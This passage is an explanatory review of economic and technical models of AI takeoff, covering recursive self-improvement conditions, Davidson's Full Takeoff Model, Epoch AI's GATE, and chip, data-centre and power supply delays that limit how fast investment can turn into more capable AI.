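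Tadepalli estimates capability from the evaluator METR's data on the growing length of tasks that AI can complete and from the spread of task lengths in METR's test suite. The best guess is that each doubling of cumulative research cuts the share of tasks only people can do by a factor of about 2.5. That raises the ceiling about 11-fold, when twofold would be enough. The margin is much smaller for efficiency, where each doubling of research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely above the twofold gain that the loop needs.

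Tadepalli then varied the six inputs across their plausible ranges in 200,000 random draws. Both conditions held in 49% of them. The ranges reflect the spread of published evidence, so Tadepalli points out that 49% is not the probability of an explosion. For investment, the more informative result is that in another 37% of draws, capability grew fast enough and only efficiency fell short. Those cases need more AI workers, which more chips would also supply. Tadepalli holds the stock of chips fixed, so the model can't show how often buying more chips would make up for the shortfall.

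Jones and Tonetti apply the same reasoning to the whole economy. They estimate that 87% of US productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened if firms had automated no new tasks after 1950, even with the same improvements in machines for tasks already automated. Most of the growth came from moving tasks to machines, and comparatively little from those improvements.

They then simulate a future in which automation produces ideas that lead to more automation. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth accelerates for at least 50 years but reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, incomes become infinite, but only once machines take over the last weak links, around 2060.

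These results are hard to reconcile with six years, but part of the disagreement comes from different starting points. Jones and Tonetti simulate a gradual approach to full automation. Once human-level AI exists, thinking that only people can do should no longer hold research back. The remaining bottlenecks would be physical: factories, laboratory work, and computing power for experiments. Economists know little about how much the supply of computing power would limit research. Estimates of how easily research labour can substitute for it range from not at all to very easily. If it does limit research, AI researchers will need more chips to test their ideas, and investment will matter more.

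### Three loops in one condition

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, put the research loop and the money loops into one condition:

core loop + indirect economic loop + direct economic loop > 1

The core loop is the research-automation feedback, in which more capable AI finds better algorithms. In the indirect economic loop, more capable AI raises output, which pays for more training compute and data, and these make AI more capable without any new algorithms. In the direct economic loop, the output pays for research chips, which run experiments or AI researchers that help improve the algorithms.

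The strength of each loop is the product of the elasticities along it. Using r for the return to research, the three terms can be written as

(r × e × c) + y × (c + d) + (r × m × y × c) > 1

Here c is how strongly capability responds to algorithmic efficiency or training compute, which Cunningham and colleagues treat as equivalent in their calibration, and d is how strongly capability responds to data. Similarly, e is how strongly research effort responds to capability, m is how strongly research effort responds to computing power, and y is how strongly output responds to capability.

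The calibration covers only the core loop. It uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score, as the measure of capability. Algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year, so r is set to 1. Across past models, c is about 6.5, so doubling effective compute adds about 4.5 points to the index. The loop sustains itself only if those 4.5 points double research effort, which then doubles efficiency again. That requires about 15% more research effort per point, since 1/6.5 is about 0.15.

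They estimate that the actual figure is about 9%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the company released in February 2025. At that time, studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. By 2026, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain, which compounds to about 9% a point over 16 points.

As an illustration, the core loop is 1 × 0.09 × 6.5, or about 0.6 of the threshold, which leaves 0.4 for the economic loops to supply. Both numbers are uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. If the true gain was twofold, the core loop is about 0.3 and the gap is 0.7. But they also cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year when every stage of development is included. That would raise r to about 2.1 and the core loop to about 1.2, enough to pass the threshold without the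 economic loops. They also expect the 9% to rise, because they think AI's help with research has been growing faster than its score.

### What the economic loops would have to supply

Cunningham and colleagues don't estimate the economic loops, but their figures give a rough idea of how strong the loops would need to be. If we leave out data and assume that computing power accounts for two-thirds of research effort, the two economic terms add up to 6.5 × y × (1 + 2/3), or about 11 times y. The two-thirds share is in line with an estimate they cite that researchers' pay is about a third of the cost of training a model. To supply the missing 0.4, each point on the index would have to raise output by just under 4%.

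If output means the gross domestic product (GDP) of the whole economy, this is far from true. If it were true, the 16 points between the two Claude models would have raised GDP by about 80%. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives cited in the paper, nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years, and on average the executives expected it to add 0.8% to output over the next three. If 16 points add 0.8%, the economic loops supply about 0.005.

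Output can also mean the revenue of a single AI company, which has roughly tripled each year according to Cunningham and colleagues. The 16 points took more than a year, so each one came with at least 7% more revenue. If capability gains caused all of that growth, they would add over 0.7 to the total and carry it past the threshold. This overstates the effect, because revenue also grew as customers caught up with what older models could do. But Cunningham and colleagues still think that firm-level loops are already operating and could accelerate AI without much effect on GDP.

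The two answers differ because AI companies are taking a larger share of the world's spending. As that share approaches its maximum, y must fall towards the figure for the whole economy.

### A growing income and a rising share

The growth models don't include this rise in share. Cunningham and colleagues assume that stocks of chips and data accumulate in proportion to output, so 1% more output brings 1% more investment. Davidson and colleagues also keep investment proportional to output. The assumption is reasonable for an economy over decades, but it leaves out the surge that Bostrom had in mind.

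Adding such a surge to the models wouldn't push a loop above the threshold if the share of income spent on AI then stayed fixed. If the world raises that share from 1% to 10%, it buys ten times as many chips, but 1% more income still buys 1% more chips, and every elasticity in the condition stays the same. *GATE* is better suited to the question because its investors choose how much to spend. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that *GATE* supports much larger investments in AI.

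A surge could still shorten the interval a good deal, because a loop below the threshold amplifies its inputs. With the core loop at 0.6, growth in computing power from outside the loop leads in the long run to 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5 times as much algorithmic progress as it would without the loop. The gain lasts only as long as spending keeps growing, but it doesn't have to last long if the interval is short.

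The models also leave out funding that companies receive before they earn income. Cunningham and colleagues note that AI companies' budgets depend largely on investors' expectations rather than current revenue.

### Progress too narrow to pay for itself

The core loop needs AI that is good at improving algorithms, while the economic loops need AI that customers will pay for. Cunningham and colleagues call the first kind of ability narrow and the second broad. Algorithms are relatively easy to work on because a program can quickly check whether a change made training cheaper. Much other work has no such test, and AI may lack the data to learn how to do that work.

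Narrow abilities could therefore accelerate while broad ones don't. In the model, broad abilities accelerate too only if their response to better algorithms doesn't weaken too fast. If it weakens too fast, AI research speeds up but sales don't keep pace, so the economic loops add little to the core loop. The resulting AI would be too narrow to count as superintelligence. Investors might still fund it if they took rapid progress in AI research as a sign that broad abilities would follow.

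Even the narrow acceleration may be brief, because the elasticities don't have to stay constant. If training consists of two processes that cost the same and AI can improve only one of them, AI can cut the cost of training by at most half, and then the feedback stops. Some algorithms are also close to their limits. Software that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed. In one METR test on training a small language model faster, AI agents made low-cost improvements at first but almost stopped improving after spending a few thousand dollars.

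The most important assumption for investors may be that algorithms and training compute are interchangeable. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that much past algorithmic progress has helped large training runs far more than small ones. They give an extreme version in which capability equals T times the smaller of A and T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. With T at 10, capability can't exceed 100, no matter how good the algorithms become. Doubling T raises the limit to 400. If reality is anything like this, automated researchers would soon run out of useful discoveries unless somebody kept paying for larger training runs, and the core loop would depend on the economic ones.

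The paper also includes a reply to its own argument, which is that researchers may have found algorithms that suit large training runs because companies kept building larger ones. If computing power stopped growing, people and AI would have more reason to look for methods that work well at a fixed size, as university laboratories already do.

### The slower loops

Cunningham and colleagues calibrate the core loop alone, both for simplicity and because, they say, the larger economic loops will be slower. Tadepalli holds the stock of chips fixed for a similar reason. He judges that computing power is unlikely to become part of the feedback over the short periods in which people worry an intelligence explosion could happen.

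This is a sound reason if the question is whether AI research could run away within months, but it doesn't show that the economic loops are weak. The explosion conditions add up fast and slow loops without regard to speed, because they describe where growth is heading and not how long it takes. A loop that runs through new chip factories could supply the missing 0.4 and still have no effect during an interval that ends before the factories open. Over ten years, the same loop could determine whether progress accelerates or fades.

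## What simulations say about an investment surge

Researchers build simulations to estimate how many years these feedback loops would take. A simulation starts from the state of AI and the economy at one moment, calculates what would happen next, and repeats the calculation for as many years as the researcher chooses.

*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) describes a simulation called the Full Takeoff Model, in which Davidson set in advance how fast investment would grow. *GATE* instead calculates the amount of investment.

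### Inside the Full Takeoff Model

In 2023, companies were investing tens of billions of dollars a year in AI. Davidson thought AI could readily automate less than 1% of cognitive tasks at the time. By "readily" he meant that organisations could profitably make the necessary changes within a year if they prioritised them. According to *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, he combined earlier economic models of automation with biological anchors, Ajeya Cotra's forecasting framework, which estimates how much computation it would take to train human-level AI.

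At every step in time, the program makes the same calculations:

1. It multiplies software efficiency, computation per dollar and dollars spent to get the effective compute of the largest training run.
2. It converts that figure into the share of tasks AI can automate, provided there are enough chips to replace the people who do those tasks.
3. It divides the world's workers, machines and chips between AI research, training and the rest of the economy.
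4. It works out how much software, hardware and world output grow as a result, and starts again with the new figures.

In the best-guess version, training human-level AI with 2020 algorithms would take 10^36 calculations, and training AI that could do a fifth of all tasks would take 10^32.

Investment speeds up at "wake-up", the moment when AI could readily automate 6% of cognitive tasks. According to *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, that much automation would add about $3 trillion a year to world output. After wake-up, investment grows at these rates:

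| Quantity | Growth after wake-up |
|---|---|
| Largest training run's share of the world's AI chips | About threefold a year, up to a cap |
| World spending on AI chips | Doubles about every three years |
| Spending on hardware research | 17% a year |
| Spending on software research | 25% a year |

Davidson called these rates guesses. For chips, he looked at recent semiconductor sales, how long it takes to build a factory, and how fast countries expanded munitions production in wartime. For hardware research, his comparisons included US defence and space research after the Second World War.

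Wake-up affects software and hardware progress at very different speeds. Software research was already growing by about 20% a year, so wake-up adds only about five percentage points. Growth in hardware research rises more, from about 5% to 17% a year, but hardware progress depends on cumulative spending. Three years after wake-up, cumulative spending is growing by only about 7% a year, and its growth rate takes around eight years to pass 10%.

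Developers can raise the largest training run's share of chips much sooner, because the chips already exist. The surge's fastest effect is therefore mostly to move existing chips into one run. But if that run's share can rise only tenfold, tripling it every year reaches the limit in about two years.

### Eight years, twelve, five or three

Davidson reports several answers for the length of takeoff, which he measures from 20% automation to 100%.

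| Version | Time from 20% to 100% |
|---|---|
| Toy model with rising investment and no help from AI | 8 years |
| Full model with rising investment and no help from AI | 12 years |
| Full model with help from AI | 5 years |
| Median of 10,000 runs with varied settings | 3 years |

In the toy model, effective compute in the largest training run grows by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year at first, and by about 0.4 once that run's share of chips stops rising. At an average of 0.5 a year, it takes eight years to cover the four orders of magnitude between human-level and superhuman AI.

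The full model adds obstacles that the toy model ignores, and these lengthen the period to 12 years. For example, manufacturers may have to upgrade or build factories before they can produce a better chip, and researchers working at the same time partly duplicate each other's efforts. When AI also takes over a growing share of research and production, the period shortens to five years.

The median is lower still for two reasons. Davidson excluded combinations of settings that implied AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of AI research, which reduced the typical distance from four orders of magnitude to 3.3. He also allowed for the possibility that AI research is easier to automate than other work. The results still vary widely, with a tenth of the runs taking 0.8 years or less and another tenth taking 12.5 years or more.

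Investment rises in every version, so comparing them doesn't show its full effect. But the toy model's growth rates allow a rough estimate. If the budget for the largest training run stayed flat while research spending grew as before, covering the four orders of magnitude would take about 50% longer.

Investment also accounts for some of the seven years that automation saves, because a richer world spends more on AI. For example, if automation raises economic growth from 3% to 7% a year, training budgets grow four percentage points faster. This is a small addition while the share of chips used by the largest training run is tripling every year.

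In a comparison with Cotra's framework, Davidson estimates that faster growth in training budgets brings human-level AI forward by about two years, and that help from less capable AI brings it forward by about six. When he varied the model's settings one at a time, the seven that most affected the length of takeoff included the difficulty of building human-level AI and the returns to software research, but none of the growth rates for investment.

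Investment matters more when takeoff is very fast. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, larger training budgets are central to takeoffs that last less than a year. Suppose the largest training run still uses only 1% of the world's chips when AI can do a fifth of tasks, and human-level AI needs just ten times as much effective compute. A developer could then reach human-level AI by using 10% of the chips.

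### After human-level AI

All of these figures cover only progress up to human-level AI. Davidson estimated that going from there to superintelligence would take less than a year, because human-level AI would boost software research tenfold. Human researchers were already doubling the efficiency of AI software about once a year. Given that boost, and because AI researchers would need no sleep, he expected the first doubling after human-level AI to take a month or less.

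New investment would have much less effect in so short a time. If spending on chips doubles every three years, it grows by about 26% in one year, whereas software that doubled in efficiency every month would become about 4,000 times as efficient over the same year.

That pace may be too optimistic. In the simulation, Davidson cautiously assumes that software had been doubling only every 2.5 years. A tenfold speedup would then mean a doubling every three months, or a 16-fold gain in a year. Even this gain is far more than the growth in chip spending would contribute.

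Davidson also expected the supply of computing power to be growing very quickly by then, because earlier AI would already have helped to design chips and to build and run factories. This growth, too, depends more on automation than on investors' reaction to human-level AI. He acknowledged that expensive experiments and training runs lasting months could slow progress, but still expected superintelligence within a year.

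### Harder final tasks and an earlier wake-up

The way the model's code sets the timing of wake-up can give odd results. It calculates the requirements for low levels of automation from the effective compute needed for human-level AI and the gap between that and the 20% mark. In orders of magnitude, wake-up falls below the 20% mark by about a third of the gap between the 20% mark and human level.

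If the gap is four orders of magnitude, wake-up takes about a twentieth of the effective compute needed for AI to do 20% of tasks. At the toy model's initial pace, wake-up would come about two years before AI reached that level. So developers could use up much of the room to raise the largest run's share of chips before AI could do 20% of tasks.

If a user decides that the hardest tasks need a thousand times more effective compute than Davidson thought, but leaves the 20% mark where it is, the gap widens to seven orders of magnitude. Wake-up then arrives about two and a half years earlier, because it needs only about 1/200 as much effective compute as the 20% mark, although the user has learned nothing about the easy tasks.

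There is some reason to link the two ends of the range. If tasks above the 20% mark vary greatly in difficulty, tasks below it may too, and the easiest would then be very easy. But the link is only a guess, and it affects the results. With an alternative formula that keeps the early requirements fixed, the timing of wake-up doesn't change. That formula also makes it harder to automate half of all tasks, and takeoff lasts 11 years instead of 8.6.

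Another problem is that investors in the model never lose interest. Suppose AI quickly automates a set of easy tasks and then stalls because developers lack good training data for the rest. Actual investors might cut their spending, but in the simulation spending keeps rising on schedule.

Davidson acknowledged that he hadn't modelled the incentives to invest, and called his assumptions about investment "hacky". To allow for the model's limitations, he generally lengthened his estimates of takeoff by about 30%. But he also added about ten percentage points to the chance that takeoff would last less than a year, mostly in case AI's abilities jumped suddenly.

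### A planner in place of investors

*GATE* addresses incentives by calculating how much investment would be worthwhile. In its model, a single imaginary planner runs the world economy, in place of separate companies and investors. The planner divides the economy's output between consumption, computing hardware, hardware research, software research and other capital, such as buildings and machines. It looks for the spending path that gives people the most benefit from consumption over time, counting future benefits for less.

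The planner therefore gives up consumption now only if the return is large enough. Potlogea and Ho estimate that workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, much of which would go to AI under full automation. If the whole $50 trillion counted as a gain and future benefits were not discounted, an extra $25 trillion of spending would break even by bringing full automation forward six months.

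Two features of chips limit how fast the planner buys them. One is that chips wear out or become obsolete, at a rate of about 30% a year, so a planner who buys too early loses much of the value before AI can use it. The other is an adjustment cost, which Epoch AI includes because producing many chips in a short time makes each additional one more expensive. The average price of the chips added in a year, as a multiple of the ordinary price, is

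((1 + a × x)^χ − 1) / (χ × a × x)

Here x is the year's additions divided by the existing stock, a sets the timescale, and χ (chi) sets how steeply costs rise. *GATE* uses values of χ above two. If a is one year and χ is three, for example, adding 10% to the stock in a year costs about 10% more per chip than usual. Adding 100% costs 2.3 times the usual price per chip, and adding 300% costs seven times. Tripling the additions from 100% to 300% would therefore cost the planner nine times as much in total.

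If adjustment costs (the extra costs of buying chips quickly) rise steeply, chips accumulate more slowly, and a far-sighted planner has a reason to start buying years before AI becomes very valuable. If these costs rise only gently, the planner can wait and then buy many chips at once, in a surge that could be big enough to shorten the time between human-level AI and superintelligence.

### How much the planner spends

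When Epoch AI launched *GATE* in March 2025, it reported that worldwide investment in computing could exceed 10% of world output, about 50 times the level at the time. The model's planner invests in anticipation of automation, so most of the benefits would come later. With the default settings, the planner immediately devotes 20% of world output, or nearly $20 trillion a year, to AI, which Epoch AI called unrealistic.

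A few months later, Potlogea and Ho gave a higher figure of $25 trillion for 2025, or 24% of world output. They then tested two reasons why actual investors might spend less.

First, a company that pays for research captures only part of the benefit, because its rivals can learn from the results. Potlogea and Ho represented this by making research seem to the planner only a tenth as effective as it really was, and investment in 2025 hardly changed. The adjustment applies only to research, so it doesn't directly lower the return on buying chips.

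Second, investors don't know how far automation will go. Potlogea and Ho gave the planner a 50% chance that AI would never automate more than 30% of tasks, and a 50% chance that it could eventually automate them all. This uncertainty and the research adjustment together cut investment to about 15% of world output, or roughly $16 trillion, still dozens of times what the world was spending.

Uncertainty also affects when a surge might happen. In *GATE*, the planner can't tell which possibility is correct until AI reaches 30% automation, because both predict the same progress up to that point. Once AI passes 30%, the planner knows that full automation is possible and has a strong reason to spend more. This resembles Davidson's wake-up, except that the planner is responding to evidence.

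The new spending would again begin well before human-level AI. It would begin near human level only if investors doubted until almost the end that AI could do the remaining tasks, for instance because they expected it to stop at 95% of tasks.

### Why actual investors spent less

The world did not invest $25 trillion in AI in 2025. Potlogea and Ho suggest several possible reasons, including fear of future taxes or regulation, the unknown cost of robots, and a reluctance to believe in drastic change. They accept that the model may be missing something investors can see, but still treat the result as some evidence that the world invests too little. However, the gap between simulated and actual spending is so wide that it may be mostly due to errors in the model.

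Wachter and Wachter work in the opposite direction, using what companies actually invest to infer how much growth those companies expect from AI.

In their podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, the economists Benzell and Fradkin (2025) object that the planner receives all the gains from automation and never duplicates work. Real companies receive only some of the gains, and several train similar models at the same time. Benzell would divide the training figures by five to represent five leading laboratories. That would remove about 0.7 orders of magnitude, which he thought might delay progress by only a year.

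Competition could also push investment up. The economist Ben Golub, who reviewed the model for Epoch AI, notes that companies in a winner-take-all market may overinvest to secure a future monopoly. Fradkin guessed that this effect would be weaker than the opposite one, where companies underinvest because rivals share the benefits.

Benzell's point about saving is a stronger objection to a surge near human level. People who expect AI to make them rich soon have less reason to save, so they may consume more now and leave less money for chips. *GATE* includes this effect but, Benzell thinks, may underestimate it. If he is right, the prospect of human-level AI would increase the demand for investment while reducing the savings available to fund it.

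Benzell and Fradkin also couldn't make the model produce a future without rapid growth. Even with the most pessimistic settings they tried, the world economy was growing by 10% a year in 2030. The default settings gave 23% growth in 2027, an outcome to which Benzell and Fradkin assigned a probability of about one in a thousand.

Potlogea and Ho agree that the figure for 2027 is far too high. But they still found explosive growth around full automation, even with the limits on research and foresight and with workers unable to change jobs when AI takes over their tasks. They argue that if researchers keep adding obstacles until the results look normal, they may be forcing the model to give the answer they want. Epoch AI's guide to the model presents the results as conditional on the model's assumptions, not as forecasts. It also warns that some strange results may come from errors in the optimisation,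 and recommends changing the settings slightly to see whether they persist.

### What a planner can't buy

*GATE* is a poor guide to the interval between human-level AI and superintelligence, because it has no category beyond the automation of all human tasks. It also makes research progress depend on money spent, not on the number of people or AI systems doing the work. In the model, AI can therefore speed up research by making the world richer or further investment more attractive, but the model doesn't separately represent AI researchers who speed up research on a fixed budget.

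Ryan Greenblatt, another reviewer, said he couldn't tell how the model accounted for faster and more capable AI speeding up research. Potlogea and Ho acknowledge that the model can't produce a software intelligence explosion as usually understood, with AI rapidly improving itself without much change in the wider economy. They say software could improve by several orders of magnitude in a year only if the whole economy also grew at an absurd rate, such as 1,000%.

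Golub calls some of the assumptions about adjustment costs controversial. Under those assumptions, chips in *GATE* become available as soon as the planner pays for them, and hurrying only makes them more expensive. This matters especially for a short interval, because *GATE* itself cites a construction time of 1.6 to 2.2 years for a chip factory. A planner willing to pay seven times the usual price can quadruple the world's computing power within a year, but an actual investor who offered the same price might still have to wait for the factory to be finished.

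## How long money takes to become better AI

Money can buy computing power within weeks if the chips already exist, but a new chip factory takes three to five years to reach full production. If superintelligence follows soon after human-level AI, much of what investors might order when human-level AI arrives would come too late to affect the transition.

### From payment to working chips

The fastest way to get more chips is to rent someone else's. In the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue and usage were growing at a rate of 80-fold a year. The company had planned for tenfold growth and ran short of computing power. In May it agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. According to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026), SpaceX would provide the whole site within the month.

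According to SpaceX's filing to investors, quoted by the software developer Willison (2026), Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with a lower fee in the first two months while capacity grows. Either side can end the deal on 90 days' notice. The deal gave one leading developer many more chips without adding to the world's stock. SpaceX also trains its own AI, so it could want the chips back just when human-level AI made them most valuable.

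New chips are quick to install once they arrive. Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief and interim chief executive, told investors in November 2026 that large cloud companies had got Nvidia's latest systems running in about a month, half the time the previous generation took. *直击英伟达财报电话会* (王 and 谭, 2026) also reports Nvidia's forecast that preassembled containers could cut on-site work from six months to as little as 14 days, if power, cooling and network connections are ready.

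Getting new chips takes longer. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes chips for Nvidia and many others, told investors in January 2026 that customers now engage with it at least two to three years in advance, according to the transcript on SemiWiki. A newcomer might get chips sooner by buying another buyer's place in the queue, but that buyer then has to wait. Small expansions take time too. Lead times for the equipment for packaging, the step that joins chips to their memory, have reached eight months, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*.

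The chips also need a building. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives a range of 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to one gigawatt of power, the scale of the largest AI sites. The shortest time was a projection by Elon Musk's company xAI for its Colossus 2 site. Construction may be getting faster. SynMax's *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026) reports that build times have fallen by five months, based on 138 projects, though it counts only projects that broke ground. Delays are also common enough to affect these timelines. At OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, the builder planned to finish two buildings in March 2026, but they weren't online in June, according to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*.

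Getting power to a data centre can take longer than building it. In the United States, developers wait four years for power on average, according to an industry report cited in Lovely's *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?* (2026). A company that builds a data centre in 12 months must have avoided that wait, for example by choosing a site that already has a connection. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* gives the example of a planned site in Lordstown, Ohio, where a factory already has a substation. The town has since banned any further data centres.

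Chip factories take longest. In the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), TSMC chief executive C.C. Wei said that a new factory takes two to three years to build and another one to two to reach full production, and that there are "no shortcuts". TSMC can get some extra output sooner by changing what its existing factories make. TechSoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings* reports that the company is converting equipment from an older generation of chips to a newer one.

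Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that human researchers need years of education or onboarding. Human-level AI would largely remove this delay, because each new copy could start with everything the previous one knew.

### Three months, one year or five years

Suppose investors place all these orders on the day human-level AI arrives. The table shows how much of the time between human-level and superhuman AI would be left once each purchase started working.

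| Purchase | Delay | Left of 3 months | Left of 1 year | Left of 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renting chips, or installing delivered ones | About 1 month | 67% | 92% | 98% |
| New chips, without a place in the queue | 2–3 years | None | None | 40–60% |
| One-gigawatt data centre | 1–3.6 years | None | None | 28–80% |
| New power supply, US average | 4 years | None | None | 20% |
| Chip factory at full production | 3–5 years | None | None | 0–40% |
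| Newly trained human researchers | Years | None | Little or none | Some |

A company can order chips, start building and apply for power at the same time, so its total wait is roughly as long as the slowest of the three. It then has to turn the chips into better AI. Running more copies of an existing model takes little extra time, but designing and training a new one can take months.

In a three-month interval, new money could therefore do little except move existing chips between uses or owners. A developer could also stop serving some customers and use those chips for research, though it would lose revenue. Developers would depend almost entirely on chips already installed when the interval began.

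In a one-year interval, companies could also speed up projects that were nearly finished. They would have good reason to do so even without human-level AI. Kress estimated that a one-gigawatt data centre could bring in nearly $50 billion a year, so opening it three months early could be worth more than $10 billion. But a data centre started on the first day would open no earlier than the end of the year.

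Five years is long enough for every kind of spending to matter, though a factory ordered on the first day might not reach full production until the end.

### Paying more for the same chips

If the number of chips is fixed and every developer doubles its budget for renting them, rents double and each developer gets as many chips as before. The extra money then goes to the owners of the chips and does not speed up AI.

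Something like this seems to have happened in 2026, although the number of chips was growing. According to figures from the data firm Silicon Data, reported in 钛媒体's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*, the price of renting Nvidia's B200 chip at short notice rose by 28% between May and November. At the higher price, a fixed budget buys 22% fewer hours than before the rise, and a doubled budget buys only 56% more.

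Prices rose by 22% for 12-month contracts and by 14% for 24-month contracts, which suggests that renters expected the shortage to ease. But the rent for the newer B300 fell by 5.7% in the last week of November, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

Old chips normally lose value as better ones appear, but Kress said customers were renewing leases on Nvidia's older Hopper chips at up to twice the original price. High rents also weaken the incentive that human-level AI would create. 80,000 Hours used $2 as the hourly cost of a chip, but the B200 rented for $9.52 an hour in late November. The two figures may not refer to equally powerful chips, but if a chip's work is worth $20 an hour, a developer paying $2 in rent keeps $18, while one paying $9.52 keeps $10.48.

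Shortages don't always raise prices. TSMC's CEO, C.C. Wei, told shareholders in June that the company would keep its prices stable even though it wouldn't be able to meet demand for a long time (Morales, 2026, *TSMC CEO C.C. Wei says, 'It will be a long time'*). When prices stay stable during a shortage, customers have to queue, and a developer in a hurry can't simply outbid the others. But by October, TSMC was reportedly considering raising its packaging prices by 20%.

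Chipmakers also face shortages when they build factories. Between December 2025 and July 2026, TSMC nearly doubled its forecast of the equipment it would need. It used to build four or five factories at a time and is now working on almost 20, but it has trouble finding enough skilled construction workers, according to *TSMC "AI 수요 30년간 처음"…반도체 장비 수요 1.9배로* (박, 2026). AlphaSense's *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings* lists rising costs for tools, materials and labour. If a chipmaker spends 50% more on construction while its costs rise by 20%, it can build only 25% more.

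The same reasoning applies to power and researchers. A data centre site becomes more valuable if it already has electricity, but paying more for the site doesn't add another power connection. If several companies try to hire the same experienced people, pay rises long before universities can train more.

Higher prices eventually increase supply, sometimes quickly. According to 80,000 Hours, American car factories switched to making military planes soon after the Second World War broke out. They could do so because they already had the buildings, machines and workers. TSMC's conversion of older equipment is similar on a smaller scale, but a car factory can't be turned into a factory for advanced chips. The wartime example is more relevant to robots. 80,000 Hours suggests that the world's car factories, which make about 90 million cars a year, might instead make between 100 million and a billion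 human-sized robots.

### Three loops with different speeds

AI itself might relieve some of these shortages. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) considers three ways AI could improve AI, and estimates the chance that each could sustain accelerating progress on its own.

| Loop | What AI does | Chance that it sustains acceleration alone |
|---|---|---|
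| Software | Improves algorithms, training data and other software | About 50% |
| Chip technology | Designs better chips | About 65% |
| Chip production | Builds more chips, with the help of robots | About 80% |

A feedback loop accelerates if doubling its cumulative inputs more than doubles its output. Forethought estimates that software output doubles about once for each doubling of inputs, so the chance that the software loop accelerates is close to even.

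For chip technology, Forethought starts from the historical figure of about five doublings. It cuts this to three because human thinking accounts for only part of the cost of hardware research, then doubles it to six because better chips also make it possible to train more capable AI. It lowers the figure to about four to allow for easy discoveries running out, and lowers it again because some experts think today's chips are approaching fundamental limits. It still expects the figure to stay well above one.

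The argument is simplest for chip production. If robots can do all the work of building chip factories and more robots, twice as many robots can build twice as much, and any improvement in the robots pushes the loop above the threshold. But human-level AI as defined here can do cognitive tasks, and it might not control robots as well. The loop might therefore be incomplete when the interval begins.

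Forethought adds the loops' strengths together, so they are more likely to sustain acceleration jointly than separately. It puts the chance at about 75% for software and chip technology together, and about 90% for all three loops. If the loops' chances were independent, the probability that at least one succeeded alone would be higher, at about 83% and 97% respectively. Forethought expects the chances to rise and fall together, because every loop would be weaker if extra intelligence were of little use in research. It describes the work as rough, and its estimates leave out regulation and other human obstacles.

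These percentages don't measure speed. Forethought's example of accelerating growth is the human population, which took 1,100 years to double from about 200 million, then 660, 140, 60 and 40 years for the next four doublings. Growth accelerated throughout, but people living through the first doubling would hardly have noticed.

The loop most likely to sustain acceleration is probably also the slowest. 80,000 Hours reports that people who emphasise the software loop expect an intelligence explosion to take 3 to 12 months, while those who emphasise chips and robots expect 5 to 20 years. The time needed to improve chip technology varies more. A better chip design that existing factories can make doesn't have to wait for construction, but a new way of manufacturing chips may take decades to develop.

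Investment matters most in chip production, where results come slowly, and least in the software loop, which can run on chips that companies already have.

### Why a loop needs ever shorter cycles to reach infinity

Ord's "generation time" is the length of one cycle of a feedback loop. Doubling time also depends on how much each cycle increases output. For example, a loop that doubles its output every one-second cycle has the same doubling time as one that quadruples its output every two-second cycle, but half the generation time.

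Suppose that each cycle takes a year and squares the AI's ability, which starts at 2 on some scale. This differs from an example that Ord takes from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which AI systems work on making computers faster. The first doubling in speed takes two years. Because the AI systems run on these computers, they then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on.

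| Cycles completed | Fixed time: date | Fixed time: ability | Shrinking time: date | Shrinking time: speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Year 1 | 4 | Year 2 | 2 |
| 2 | Year 2 | 16 | Year 3 | 4 |
| 3 | Year 3 | 256 | Year 3.5 | 8 |
| 4 | Year 4 | 65,536 | Year 3.75 | 16 |
| 10 | Year 10 | About 10^308 | 1.4 days before the end of year 4 | 1,024 |

The squaring loop gains far more in each cycle, but it can never reach infinity, because by any date it has completed only a finite number of cycles and each has added a finite amount. In Solomonoff's example, the time taken by n cycles is

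2 + 1 + 1/2 + … = 4 × (1 − 1/2^n) years

The total time never exceeds four years, however many doublings there are, so the curve approaches a vertical line, called an asymptote.

If cycles shrink too slowly, there is no date by which infinitely many of them will have finished. For example, if they take one year, then half a year, then a third of a year, and so on, the first 31 take just over four years, the first 83 take just over five, and the total keeps growing without limit.

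Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can come arbitrarily close to zero. His examples range from seconds for changes to the software around a model, to months for better training methods, to decades for a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology. The fastest loops improve only a small part of the system, so their gains probably run out quickly unless the slower loops also advance.

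If no cycle in Solomonoff's example could take less than three months, acceleration would stop once cycles became that short, and computers would then become 16 times faster every year. Superintelligence requires only a finite improvement, so the interval from human-level to superhuman AI could still be short without an asymptote. Ord notes that even a constant tenfold speedup would produce a decade of human-only progress each year.

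### Research that has to wait for results

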